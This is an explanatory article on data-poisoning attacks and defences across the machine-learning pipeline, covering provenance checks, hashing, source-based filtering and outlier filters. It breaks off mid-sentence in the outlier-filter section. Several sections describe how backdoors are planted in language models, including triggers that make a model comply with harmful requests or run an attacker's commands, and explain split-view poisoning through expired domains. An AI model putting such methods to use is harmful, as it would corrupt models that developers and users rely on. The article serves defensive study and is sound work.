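# Defences against data poisoning across the machine learning pipeline: provenance checks, outlier filtering, differential privacy and human review

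## How poisoned data changes a model, and where it enters

In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters training examples to change what a machine learning model learns. Each such example is called a *poison*. A model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them step by step until the model's outputs fit the examples. Because the examples determine the result, anyone who controls some of them has some control over the model. Developers of large language models can read only a small fraction of their training data, which contains hundreds of billions of words or more.

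Defenders can act before, during or after training. Before training, they can check the provenance of data (a verifiable record of where it came from and what happened to it), discard examples that look statistically odd, or ask people to review what remains. During training, they can use differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the model. Afterwards, they can inspect the model itself. How well each defence works depends heavily on the attack. Poisoned examples don't always stand out from the data around them, and although some attacks need a sizeable share of the training data, others have worked with a few hundred documents.

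### The pipeline and who can tamper with it

The pipeline for a language model has roughly seven stages. Image classifiers skip some of them, and developers repeat or overlap others, but the order is consistent enough to show where each attack and defence fits.

| Stage | What happens | Who could tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Crawlers copy web pages; developers license or gather other data | Anyone who can publish, edit or comment on a page, or who buys an expired domain that a dataset still points to |
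| Curation | Developers extract text, remove duplicates and discard low-quality pages | Insiders; outsiders who rehearse their text against published filters |
| Labelling | People or programs attach an answer to each example | Annotators, and outside services whose labels a developer reuses |
| Pretraining | The model learns general patterns from the largest dataset | A hired training provider, or the publisher of a ready-made model |
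| Fine-tuning | The model learns a task or a manner of responding from a much smaller dataset | Contractors who write examples; suppliers of text from other models |
| Preference training | The model learns to favour the responses that raters prefer | Raters who submit false preferences |
| Evaluation | Developers test the model | Whoever supplies the test data |

The web is the entry point open to the most attackers, because using it requires no access to the developer. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text that a stranger posts in a public comment section would reach a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open training sets, and detected a comment platform on 3.4% of them. In archived copies of such pages, they replaced real comments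 with planted ones, then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters of an open dataset called Dolma 3. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures suggests that a planted comment would reach the training set from about 0.13% of pages, or roughly one in 750.

That is a low chance per attempt, but software can post comments in bulk, and all of Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The estimate comes from a simulation, since a live test would have meant defacing other people's sites. It assumes that an attacker can post on every page with a comment platform, which overstates the attacker's access to sites that require an account or moderate comments. Graf and colleagues also ran the filters on those pages with the original comments left in place, and 7.2% of the pages survived. So most of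 the loss came from ordinary quality rules that discard pages with comments, whatever the comments contain, and very little came from anything that recognised poison. Their analysis ruled out programmatic advertisements as a route, because the third-party content they put on pages does not appear in the text that crawlers save.

### Broad poisoning, backdoors and clean-label attacks

Broad poisoning lowers a model's overall performance. Suppose a spam filter learns from 10,000 emails, and someone flips the labels on 1,000 of them, marking spam as legitimate and legitimate mail as spam. The filter now learns from contradictory examples and makes more mistakes on everybody's mail. Testing it on correctly labelled emails reveals the damage, so the attack is fairly easy to notice, though a bad score does not show which examples caused it.

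In language models, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage against the share of corrupted text. They trained models in pairs, matched in architecture, amount of text and schedule, with a fraction $r$ of corrupted text in one of each pair. They then compared perplexity on clean text, a measure of how badly a model predicts what comes next. The relative increase roughly followed a power law,

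$$\Delta \approx C\,r^{a},$$

with an exponent $a$ that was not a whole number and that drifted with training time and model size. A simple argument would predict $a = 2$. If the training objective depends smoothly on $r$, a little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to $r$. The clean model sits at the bottom of a valley, where the slope of the clean loss is zero, so the loss rises only with the square of that movement. Halder and colleagues prove this and suggest that real models depart from it because rare examples carry much of the signal in language; for actual pretraining they offer that as a hypothesis. On either account, cutting the poisoning rate cuts the damage.

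A backdoor changes a model's behaviour only when the input contains a trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted one in a network that reads handwritten digits. They copied some training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy and gave the copies false labels, labelling a 1 as a 5, for example. Because that corner is dark in every clean image, the bright pixel predicted the false label perfectly, and a network trained to minimise its error will use such a cue. On clean digits, the network's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data. It failed to give the attacker's chosen label for at most 0.09% of digits with the bright pixel.

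Gu and colleagues repeated the attack on a detector for US traffic signs. A yellow square the size of a Post-it note made the detector classify 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean images fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. A developer who tests on clean images would have little reason to suspect the attack, because none of those images contains the trigger. Average accuracy can also hide a larger drop in one class. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 points on average but by 12 points for speed-limit signs, which checking each class separately would have revealed.

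The attacker in *BadNets* controls the whole training run, as a hired cloud provider would, and Gu and colleagues sometimes had to adjust training settings to make the attack work. An attacker who can only plant data can't change those settings. Gu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor in a downloaded model survives retraining. When they retrained the final layers of a backdoored US sign detector on clean Swedish signs, part of the backdoor remained, with accuracy of 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. Public model repositories often supply test data along with the model, so an attacker who tampered with a model may also have chosen the data used to test it.

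Anyone who looked closely at the doctored stop signs would see a wrong label. A clean-label attack removes that giveaway. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, set out to make a classifier mistake one chosen picture, say of an airplane, for a frog. They took an ordinary picture of a frog and altered its pixels slightly, until the network's representation of it (the vector of numbers that the network computes just before its final decision) landed beside the representation of the airplane. They call this a feature collision. The poison $p$ is the solution of

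$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x)-f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2,$$

where $f$ gives the representation, $t$ is the target airplane and $b$ the original frog. The first term pulls the poison towards the airplane inside the network. The second keeps it looking like the frog, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. A human reviewer labels the result "frog", correctly. Once the network learns to call that point a frog, it tends to sweep in the neighbouring airplane as well, and the airplane itself needs no alteration.

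Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network, using 1,800 clean pictures of dogs and fish plus one poison. The network misclassified the target picture in all 1,099 trials, while average accuracy on other images dropped by 0.2 percentage points. The setting favoured the attacker, who knew the network's parameters, and the last layer had more weights than there were training images, so it could fit any single odd example. When they retrained every layer of a small network, one poison labelled as a frog failed, because the early layers adjusted and again represented it like the other frog pictures. They then needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target picture, to succeed around 60% of the time.

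The term "clean-label" describes how a poison looks, regardless of the attacker's goal, so the three categories overlap. The frog attack is targeted. It uses no trigger and changes the output on only one chosen input. Later attacks based on gradient matching have the same aim. A correctly labelled picture can also carry a trigger, which makes the attack a clean-label backdoor. Turner and colleagues built such attacks in 2019 and found that a network can learn a correctly labelled picture from its natural features without using the trigger, so they weakened those features. Pretraining text has no labels, so the nearest equivalent is poison that reads like ordinary prose.

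### Measuring attacks and defences

Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on untampered inputs. A model with a successful backdoor scores high on both, and either figure alone can be misleading.

Attack success rate also depends on how many attempts are allowed. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted backdoors in agents that run commands on a user's computer. Their strongest attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when one success in 32 attempts was enough, and in 50.9% of single attempts. The looser count is reasonable for an attacker who gets many tries, but it isn't comparable with single-attempt figures from other studies.

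The poisoning rate is the share of training data that is poisoned. Most of this section's argument depends on the difference between this rate and the number of poisons. The rate also varies with the unit of measurement, since a long poisoned document makes up a larger share of the text than of the document count.

A filter has a true positive rate, the share of poisons it catches, and a false positive rate, the share of clean examples it wrongly flags. Because poison is rare, even a filter with a low false positive rate can flag far more clean examples than poisons. In a corpus of 100 million documents with 250 poisons, a filter with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 225 poisons, leaves 25 in the corpus, and flags about a million clean documents. A person reviewing the flagged documents would find about one poison in every 4,400.

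Both rates are hard to interpret without knowing which attack produced them. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can run published filters themselves and revise their text until it passes, which seems a fair assumption.

### How many poisons an attack needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of poisoned samples an attack needs stays nearly constant as the amount of clean data grows. Researchers had previously described attacks mainly by their poisoning rate, assuming that clean data dilutes poison. Under that assumption, large models would be comparatively safe, because 0.1% of a very large corpus is more text than most outsiders could plant. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute,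 Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, describes its pretraining poisoning experiments as the largest to that date.

The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, a standard rule for efficient training, so larger models also had far more clean data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A model with the backdoor should write normally until it meets the trigger and produce nonsense afterwards. The researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger,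 and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor.

Training on 250 poisoned documents produced the backdoor at every model size tested and raised perplexity by more than 200, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model, a share more than 20 times as large, yet the effect was much the same. The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training across sizes, once the models had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

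A second backdoor made a model switch from English to German after the trigger. To save computing, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model, Pythia 6.9B, from its halfway point and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the rate. Putting many poisoned examples in the same training batch made each less effective, perhaps because the model took fewer learning steps on poisoned data. When the team continued training on only clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they could not explain the pattern from three cases.

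The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples were needed. The team notes that developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but that researchers have studied how practical this is less than they have studied attacks through the web.

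These experiments support a narrower claim than "250 documents can poison any model". They tested simple, easily measured behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading commercial models. In the pretraining runs, Souly and colleagues tested the models without the fine-tuning and preference training that a commercial model would go through next, so they could not tell whether the backdoor would have survived that training. They raise this question themselves, and also ask whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data.

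### Replications and challenges from 2026

Hu and colleagues' results bear on both open questions. They poisoned models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to make them run a command of the attacker's choosing, then measured success after fine-tuning, preference training and a round of reinforcement learning, all on clean data. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0% at every model size, even with 32 attempts per prompt. With 2,500, it reached 1.4% at most. With 50,000 and a rare string as the trigger, it was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the smallest, middle and largest models, which looks more like noise than a trend. Each of these results came from a single run. When the team repeated a run at a higher dose, results for one configuration ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

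This result does not refute Souly and colleagues, because the two experiments tested different behaviours and measured them at different stages, and either difference could explain the gap. It does show that the figure of 250 is for one simple behaviour in models fresh from pretraining. Elsewhere in the same paper, models of different sizes were trained on the same amount of text at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The attack's success rate after all the clean training rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. The poisoned documents in that test stated the attacker's rule in ordinary prose. Imitation chat transcripts, which a filter could spot more easily, had a success rate of only 3.2% in the largest model.

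Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. They poisoned models to favour one of two rival companies, then measured how much of the bias remained after instruction tuning. A 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of it, and a 709-million-parameter model kept under 15%. Both results may be right, because learning a slight preference differs from learning a planted command and the two studies' model sizes barely overlap. Neither result can safely be extrapolated to a model a hundred times larger.

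In one fine-tuning experiment, adding clean data strengthened a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that contained the name Michael. The lists held no German. A copy of the same model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, still answered in English. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 ordinary number lists from prompts without that name, the copy answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

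Their explanation is that, in the poisoned lists, the name and the task always occur together, so training has no means of telling which of them goes with German. Clean lists without the name settle the matter. They capture this in a small regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training resists changes tied to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and $c$ is much larger. Without clean data, the last term is huge and $L$ stays near zero. With plenty of similar clean data, that term vanishes and $L$ approaches $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. At the paper's illustrative value of $c = 1{,}500$,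 this limit is 0.25 for 500 poisoned examples and 0.77 for 5,000. In the German experiment, which used 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor appeared once there were about 500 poisoned examples.

Clarke and colleagues worked with small models and poison they made themselves, and they present the formula as a simplified hypothesis. Still, a developer who fine-tunes a test model on a suspicious batch alone and sees no effect has not shown that the batch is harmless in the full mixture.

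The number of poisoned examples required also varies considerably. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned instruction tuning, models learned some planted behaviours from only 10 training examples. But Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning less than about 5% of preference data failed to plant a backdoor that worked on all prompts, so the share of poisoned data does seem to matter in that case. A near-constant count looks like a good first guess for simple backdoors, but it needs testing for other kinds of poisoning.

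### Why the percentage removed can mislead

Suppose an attacker plants $n$ poisons, the attack needs $k$ of them, and a filter has true positive rate $T$. Then $n(1-T)$ poisons get through, and the defence holds only if

$$T > 1 - \frac{k}{n}.$$

If $k$ is 250, the filter must catch more than 75% of an attacker's documents when there are 1,000 of them, more than 99% when there are 25,000, and more than 99.9% when there are 250,000. The developer does not know $n$, and $k$ may be somewhat lower than 250, though Souly and colleagues' runs with 100 documents failed. Hu and colleagues' attack needs far more poison, but they also conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall (true positive rate).

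Partial filtering does make poisoning more work for the attacker. Graf and colleagues estimate that getting 250 documents into a finished corpus through comment sections means attempting about 190,000 pages. Another filter that caught 90% of the poisoned documents still getting through would raise that to 1.9 million. Some attackers would give up at that point, but one running an automated campaign might not.

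The same filter works much better against broad poisoning, because damage to general performance falls with the poisoning rate. In the smooth case that Halder and colleagues analyse, cutting the rate tenfold cuts the damage a hundredfold. But if there are 2,500 copies of the gibberish backdoor, the filter leaves 250, which was enough to install the backdoor at every model size Souly and colleagues tried.

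## Checking where data came from and whether it was altered

Provenance checks use a document's history, while filters use its contents, so making a poisoned document look ordinary does not help an attacker get past provenance checks. These checks can establish whether a file has changed since someone recorded it, who made that record, and what people have done to the file since. Each of these needs its own technique, and developers who have established one sometimes assume they have established the others.

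### One photograph through three checks

The maintainer of an image dataset who collects a photograph of a stop sign can run the file through a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number called a hash. The same bytes always give the same hash, but changing one pixel gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. A developer who downloads the photograph a year later can check that its bytes are unchanged by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the maintainer's.

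A matching hash doesn't show who published the photograph, because an intruder on the maintainer's server could replace both the photograph and the hash. So the maintainer also signs the hash with a private key that only she holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate authority, an organisation that verifies identities, confirms that the public key is hers. The intruder can still replace the photograph but can't produce a valid signature for the new one without stealing the private key.

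The developer then shrinks the photograph to the size that his network accepts, which changes the bytes, so the original hash no longer matches. To keep the history intact, he writes and signs a log entry that records the old hash, the operation, the software version and the new hash. An auditor can repeat the operation on the original and check whether the result has the new hash. The log should be append-only, so that people can add entries but can't alter old ones without detection. One way to do this is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one.

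*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of attacks on sound classifiers, proposes combining the hashes of all files in a dataset into a Merkle tree and signing the result. The maintainer hashes each file, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. Changing any file changes this final hash. A developer could confirm that one image belongs to a signed set of 400 million images with about 29 further hashes, because $\log_2(4 \times 10^8) \approx 28.6$.

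Some fingerprints instead estimate how much two datasets overlap. *Datasig* (2025), a tool from the software security company Trail of Bits, produces compact fingerprints that can be compared without access to the data. It uses a technique called MinHash, in which the share of matching values in two fingerprints estimates the overlap between the datasets. This helps identify which known dataset a model's training data resembles, but it would be poor at detecting a small poisoning attack. If someone replaced 250 of 100 million documents, the two versions would still overlap by 99.9995%, and fingerprints of 200 values would almost certainly be identical.

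### Links and snapshots that attackers can change

Because of copyright, privacy and storage costs, the maintainers of many image datasets publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker can exploit the delay between the list's publication and the download. The attacker can buy an expired domain name and serve new images from the old addresses without changing the list. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different data at the same address.

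At 2023 prices, an attacker could buy enough lapsed domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in any of ten datasets distributed as lists of web links, for about $60 a year or less per dataset. In LAION-400M, which lists roughly 400 million captioned images, 0.01% is about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.61% of FaceScrub, a collection of faces from 2014. Older lists tend to contain more lapsed domains, but new ones have them too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that an attacker could buy for under $1,000.

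To find out whether developers still downloaded from these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, returned an error for every image request, and logged the traffic. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned those domains could have poisoned. They also trained a model on a copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, for each target and left the captions unchanged. The model gave 60% of the targeted pictures the label the researchers had chosen. In a separate test, an image safety filter that relied on the model classified 90% of the targeted harmless pictures as explicit.

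The same team described another attack, which targets datasets built from scheduled copies of a website. Wikipedia's editors remove most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever is on the page when the software copies it. The software copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. They estimated from records of past edits that frontrunning could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. Most of the other language editions they studied were more exposed, and the median across languages was 8.2%. They made no edits, and they expect that account bans and limits on editing speed would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

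### Published hashes and delayed snapshots

Hashes stop split-view poisoning. The dataset's maintainer publishes a hash beside each image's address, and the download software discards any image that doesn't match. The maintainer has to compute the hash before the attacker takes over the domain, because otherwise the hash could match a poisoned image and the software would accept it.

Websites often crop images, compress them again or replace them with sharper versions, and any of these changes stops an image from matching its original hash. Carlini and colleagues tested this on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images for which they had the original files from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who rejected every mismatch would lose the other 1.8 million. Carlini and colleagues also looked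 for real attacks on this dataset and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements.

Checking images against an exact hash discards a great deal of harmless data, because resizing or recompressing an image changes its hash. A perceptual hash stays roughly the same after such changes, so it would keep more of the data. But researchers have shown how to alter an image while preserving its perceptual hash, so an attacker could get altered images past the check.

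The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, had published SHA-256 hashes by the time the paper appeared at a security conference in 2024. Carlini and colleagues added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they logged. The check is optional, and they report that many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no hashes.

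Publishing hashes achieves little if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already included hashes. Of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified the hashes.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed changing the timing. If the software copied articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker couldn't tell when to edit a particular article and would have to keep the edit in place for the whole period. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism, so by their estimate random order would protect about

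$$1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 90\%$$

of articles. This treats every article as if editors watched it equally closely, and it assumes that the attacker doesn't use new accounts to restore deleted edits. The other proposal is to hold the snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before release. Allowing editors a day instead of five minutes raises the share of malicious edits they catch from 50% to 90%, which leaves a fifth as many in the snapshot.

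Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness. Neither remedy would catch an edit that moderators consider acceptable, and neither is easy to apply to Common Crawl, which has no moderators and no trusted earlier copy to compare against. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so an attacker would have to control more sites.

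### A signed record of the whole pipeline

Even if the downloaded files are protected, someone with access to a developer's systems could alter the cleaned dataset, the training code or the finished model. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes a Microsoft Research system that covers all of these. It adapts an earlier Microsoft system for showing where news photographs and videos came from.

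The checks rely on a manifest, a small signed file that contains the hash of a dataset, program or model and details such as its identifier and format. The dataset's creator makes and signs its manifest. Before training, the model's developer checks the signatures on the dataset and all the training software, recomputes the hashes, and stops if anything doesn't match. After training, the developer signs a manifest for the model, and users check that manifest before running the model.

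Transformation manifests record the steps between the original components and the finished model. Each manifest points to the manifests of its inputs, so a user can trace a finished model back to its original components. For instance, a fine-tuned model's manifest can point to the pretrained model's manifest, which can point to the manifests of its training and validation data. The system also writes each manifest, or its hash, to a public ledger to fix the order in which manifests were published. A signature alone relies on the signer's own clock, which the signer could set falsely.

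Large datasets are harder to check. Developers can verify a file once before training or verify each batch during training. Checking by batch requires a hash for every batch, and developers often find the best batch size only by experimenting, so the dataset's creator may need to prepare hashes for several sizes. Many existing dataset formats also have no room for a manifest, so it has to go in a separate file.

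Stokes and colleagues built the system as a web service but did not report a test against a poisoning attack. The lack of a test matters less for tampering after signing than it would for a filter, because the protection follows from the properties of hashes and signatures. A practical test would still have shown how often routine maintenance breaks the chain and how much work it takes to repair. The researchers contrast their approach with statistical detection, which produces false positives and false negatives. The contrast is fair only for changes made after signing, because data poisoned before its creator signed it passes every check.

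### Why a valid signature is not enough

A provenance record can be complete and accurate even when the data is poisoned. An attacker could publish 250 documents on a public web page, enough for the simplest backdoor in the experiments described earlier. A crawler copies them accurately, the crawl's operator hashes and signs the archive, and the developer verifies the signature and records every cleaning step. The model still trains on the poisoned documents. The same can happen with a comment posted on a reputable website, where the text benefits from the domain's reputation even though the domain's owner didn't write it.

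Knowing where data came from is useful only if someone can say which sources to trust. That may be realistic for fine-tuning data, where a developer might have a dozen contractors, each with a contract and a reputation to lose. A signature ties each batch to one of them, though poisoned data would still get through if an attacker stole an honest contractor's key or a contractor's employee was dishonest. Web data is harder, because LAION-400M alone draws on 5.6 million domains and nobody has vetted them. A developer could restrict training to a short list of known sites, but would give up most of the web and still be exposed to anyone who can post on those sites.

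A reliable record of origin also lets defenders check examples from the same source as a group. Poisoned examples that look harmless individually may do visible damage together.

### Testing each source by leaving it out

*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposes using provenance records to find poisoned data from networks of sensors. An attacker may take over a few devices but probably not all of them, so poisoned data should cluster by device. The same reasoning applies to credit card or social media accounts. The method needs a provenance record that attackers can't forge and, in its basic form, a set of examples that the developer knows to be clean.

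1. Sort the untrusted data into groups by source.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except one group.
3. Test both on the trusted examples. If the model trained without the group does better, discard the group permanently.
4. Repeat for the next group, using whatever data remains.

Writing $A(D)$ for the accuracy, on trusted examples, of a model trained on data $D$, the rule is to discard group $D_i$ whenever

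$$A(D \setminus D_i) > A(D).$$

Baracaldo and colleagues compared this with an older method called RONI ("reject on negative impact"), which judges examples one at a time. One poisoned example usually changes accuracy too little to notice, but a hundred from the same device can change it a good deal. Grouping also reduces computation, because a developer with 1,000 examples from ten devices tests ten groups instead of 1,000 examples.

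They tested the method on support vector machines, a simple kind of classifier, with attacks meant to lower accuracy. The task had two classes, so guessing would score about 50%. These are the average accuracies when each device supplied 50 examples:

| Devices compromised | No defence | Discarding by source | Calibrated RONI | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% | 93.1% |
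| 30% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 50.6% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 50.0% | 91.4% |

The method recovered much of the lost accuracy when the attacker controlled 30% or 50% of the devices, while RONI recovered almost none. But with only 10% compromised, discarding data by source left the model slightly worse than no defence. Wrongly discarding an honest device removes all 50 of its examples, and these mistakes can outweigh the benefit when there is little poison to find. Accuracy was higher with half the devices compromised than with 30%, which probably reflects noise. In a separate test with 100 examples per device, the method stopped helping once half the devices were compromised.

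The same researchers tried to reduce false positives in a follow-up, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (2018). They measured how much accuracy normally changes when a group of unpoisoned data is added or removed, then discarded a source only if its effect exceeded the average change by more than one standard deviation. With 300 trusted examples, this version improved accuracy even when 70% of the data was poisoned.

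The method can need a lot of trusted data. In one of the 2017 experiments, with 1,000 training examples, it needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defence at all, and about 280 to come close to what perfect removal of the poisoned data would achieve. In another, on handwritten digits with a training set of 120, 90 trusted examples improved accuracy a good deal, and about 150 brought it close to the level of perfect removal. Since 150 is more than the whole training set, a developer with that many trusted digits might reasonably train on those alone.

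When there is no trusted data, the developer can set aside half of each source's examples for testing. A malicious source's test examples could distort the assessment of that source, so the method leaves out each source's test examples while judging it. In a small simulation by Baracaldo and colleagues, discarding a poisoned source appeared to lower accuracy from 82% to 78% when its examples stayed in the test set. When they were left out, discarding the source raised accuracy from 82% to 93%, and the method correctly identified the source as poisoned.

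Two sources can still prevent each other's removal. In the 2018 follow-up, one source's test examples made discarding the other appear to reduce accuracy from 89% to 78%, so the method kept it. Rechecking every source after each removal fixes this but raises the number of comparisons from roughly $k$ to $k^2$ for $k$ sources. Without trusted data, the method also stopped helping once a quarter of the data was poisoned.

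None of this is easy to apply to language models. Testing each of LAION-400M's domains once would take 5.6 million rounds of training. The follow-up suggests comparing models trained on random samples of 10 to 20 groups, with and without the suspect group. Each round then takes much less computation, but the number of groups to test stays the same. An attacker could also spread poisoned data over so many accounts or domains that no single group does measurable harm.

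### How provenance fares against each attack

A hash check can detect any change made to data after it was signed, whatever the type of attack. A flipped label, a bright trigger pixel and the faint alterations in a clean-label image all change the hash, provided that it covers the labels as well as the images. The check is unusually effective against clean-label poison because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the alteration.

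Hashes and signatures don't stop any of the three kinds of poisoning if the data was already poisoned when the maintainer collected it. Testing by source can still help against broad poisoning, because the damage shows up in accuracy on clean examples, but it is likely to miss backdoors and targeted attacks. The backdoored digit classifier in *BadNets* was almost as accurate on clean digits as an untampered one, so discarding the poisoned source would hardly change its score. To notice the difference, the developer would need test examples containing the trigger, and so would already have to know what the trigger is.

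Provenance checks also limit who can attack. If only identified suppliers can add data, an outsider has to compromise one of them, and a developer who later discovers poisoned data can start by investigating those suppliers. But a single contractor who provides a tiny share of the data could still supply every example that a simple backdoor needs.

### Guidance, standards and law

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, a guide mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies recommend hashing data in storage and in transit, and keeping a signed, append-only record of where it came from and how it changed. They also recommend that whoever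 revises a dataset sign the revision. Their advice also covers data used in fine-tuning and in training on human feedback, where small datasets can have large effects.

The agencies also warn that organisations cannot assume web-scale datasets are clean. They recommend asking suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products are free of known compromised data, though this would not cover poison that nobody has found yet. They state that content credentials, which are signed details of a file's origin and edits, can't show on their own whether content is true.

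Most of the technical standards come from general computer security. Stokes and colleagues use SHA-2 hashes, the X.509 certificates that also identify websites, and two existing signature formats, one for text and one for binary files. They hoped that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity would extend its standard for media files to machine learning. The 2025 guidance adds that signatures should resist attacks by future quantum computers. The design in *Poisoned Acoustics* uses ML-DSA for this, a signature method standardised by the US standards institute NIST.

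The European Union's AI Act creates legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. Article 10 requires their providers to have suitable practices for managing training data, covering how they collected it and where it came from. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Neither article prescribes hashes or signatures. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

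## Removing outliers with simple statistics

Outlier filtering rests on the argument that attackers who want to do harm have to plant examples that look different from clean data, because training on poison that closely resembles clean data has the same effect as training on clean data. A developer can therefore discard the most unusual examples and train on the rest, without needing a record of where the data came from.

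The argument is only partly right, because the attacker decides how unusual each poison is and can make all of them unusual in the same direction. Suppose a filter discards every point more than 2 units from the mean of its class. An attacker places poisons at distance 2, just inside the threshold and all on the same side, until they make up 3% of the class's points. The mean then moves by

$$0.03 \times 2 = 0.06.$$

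Without the filter, the attacker could have placed the same poisons at distance 1,000 and moved the mean by 30. The filter reduced this shift by a factor of 500, even though it removed none of the poisons.

A shift of 0.06 may be harmless, but thresholds can't always be this tight. When each example has thousands of features, even clean points lie far from their mean, because small differences in every feature add up. With 10,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical clean point is about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ units from the mean. A threshold that keeps such points also lets in poisoned points at distance 100. If these make up 3% of the data and all lie in one direction, they move the mean by 3, or three standard deviations of the clean data in that direction.

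### Sphere and slab filters

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much harm an attacker can do to a two-class classifier protected by two such filters. Write $\mu_y$ for the mean, or centroid, of the class labelled $y$, and $\mu_{-y}$ for the centroid of the other class. The sphere filter keeps a point $x$ with label $y$ if it lies close enough to its own centroid:

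$$\|x-\mu_y\|_2 \le r_y.$$

The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two centroids, and keeps the point if

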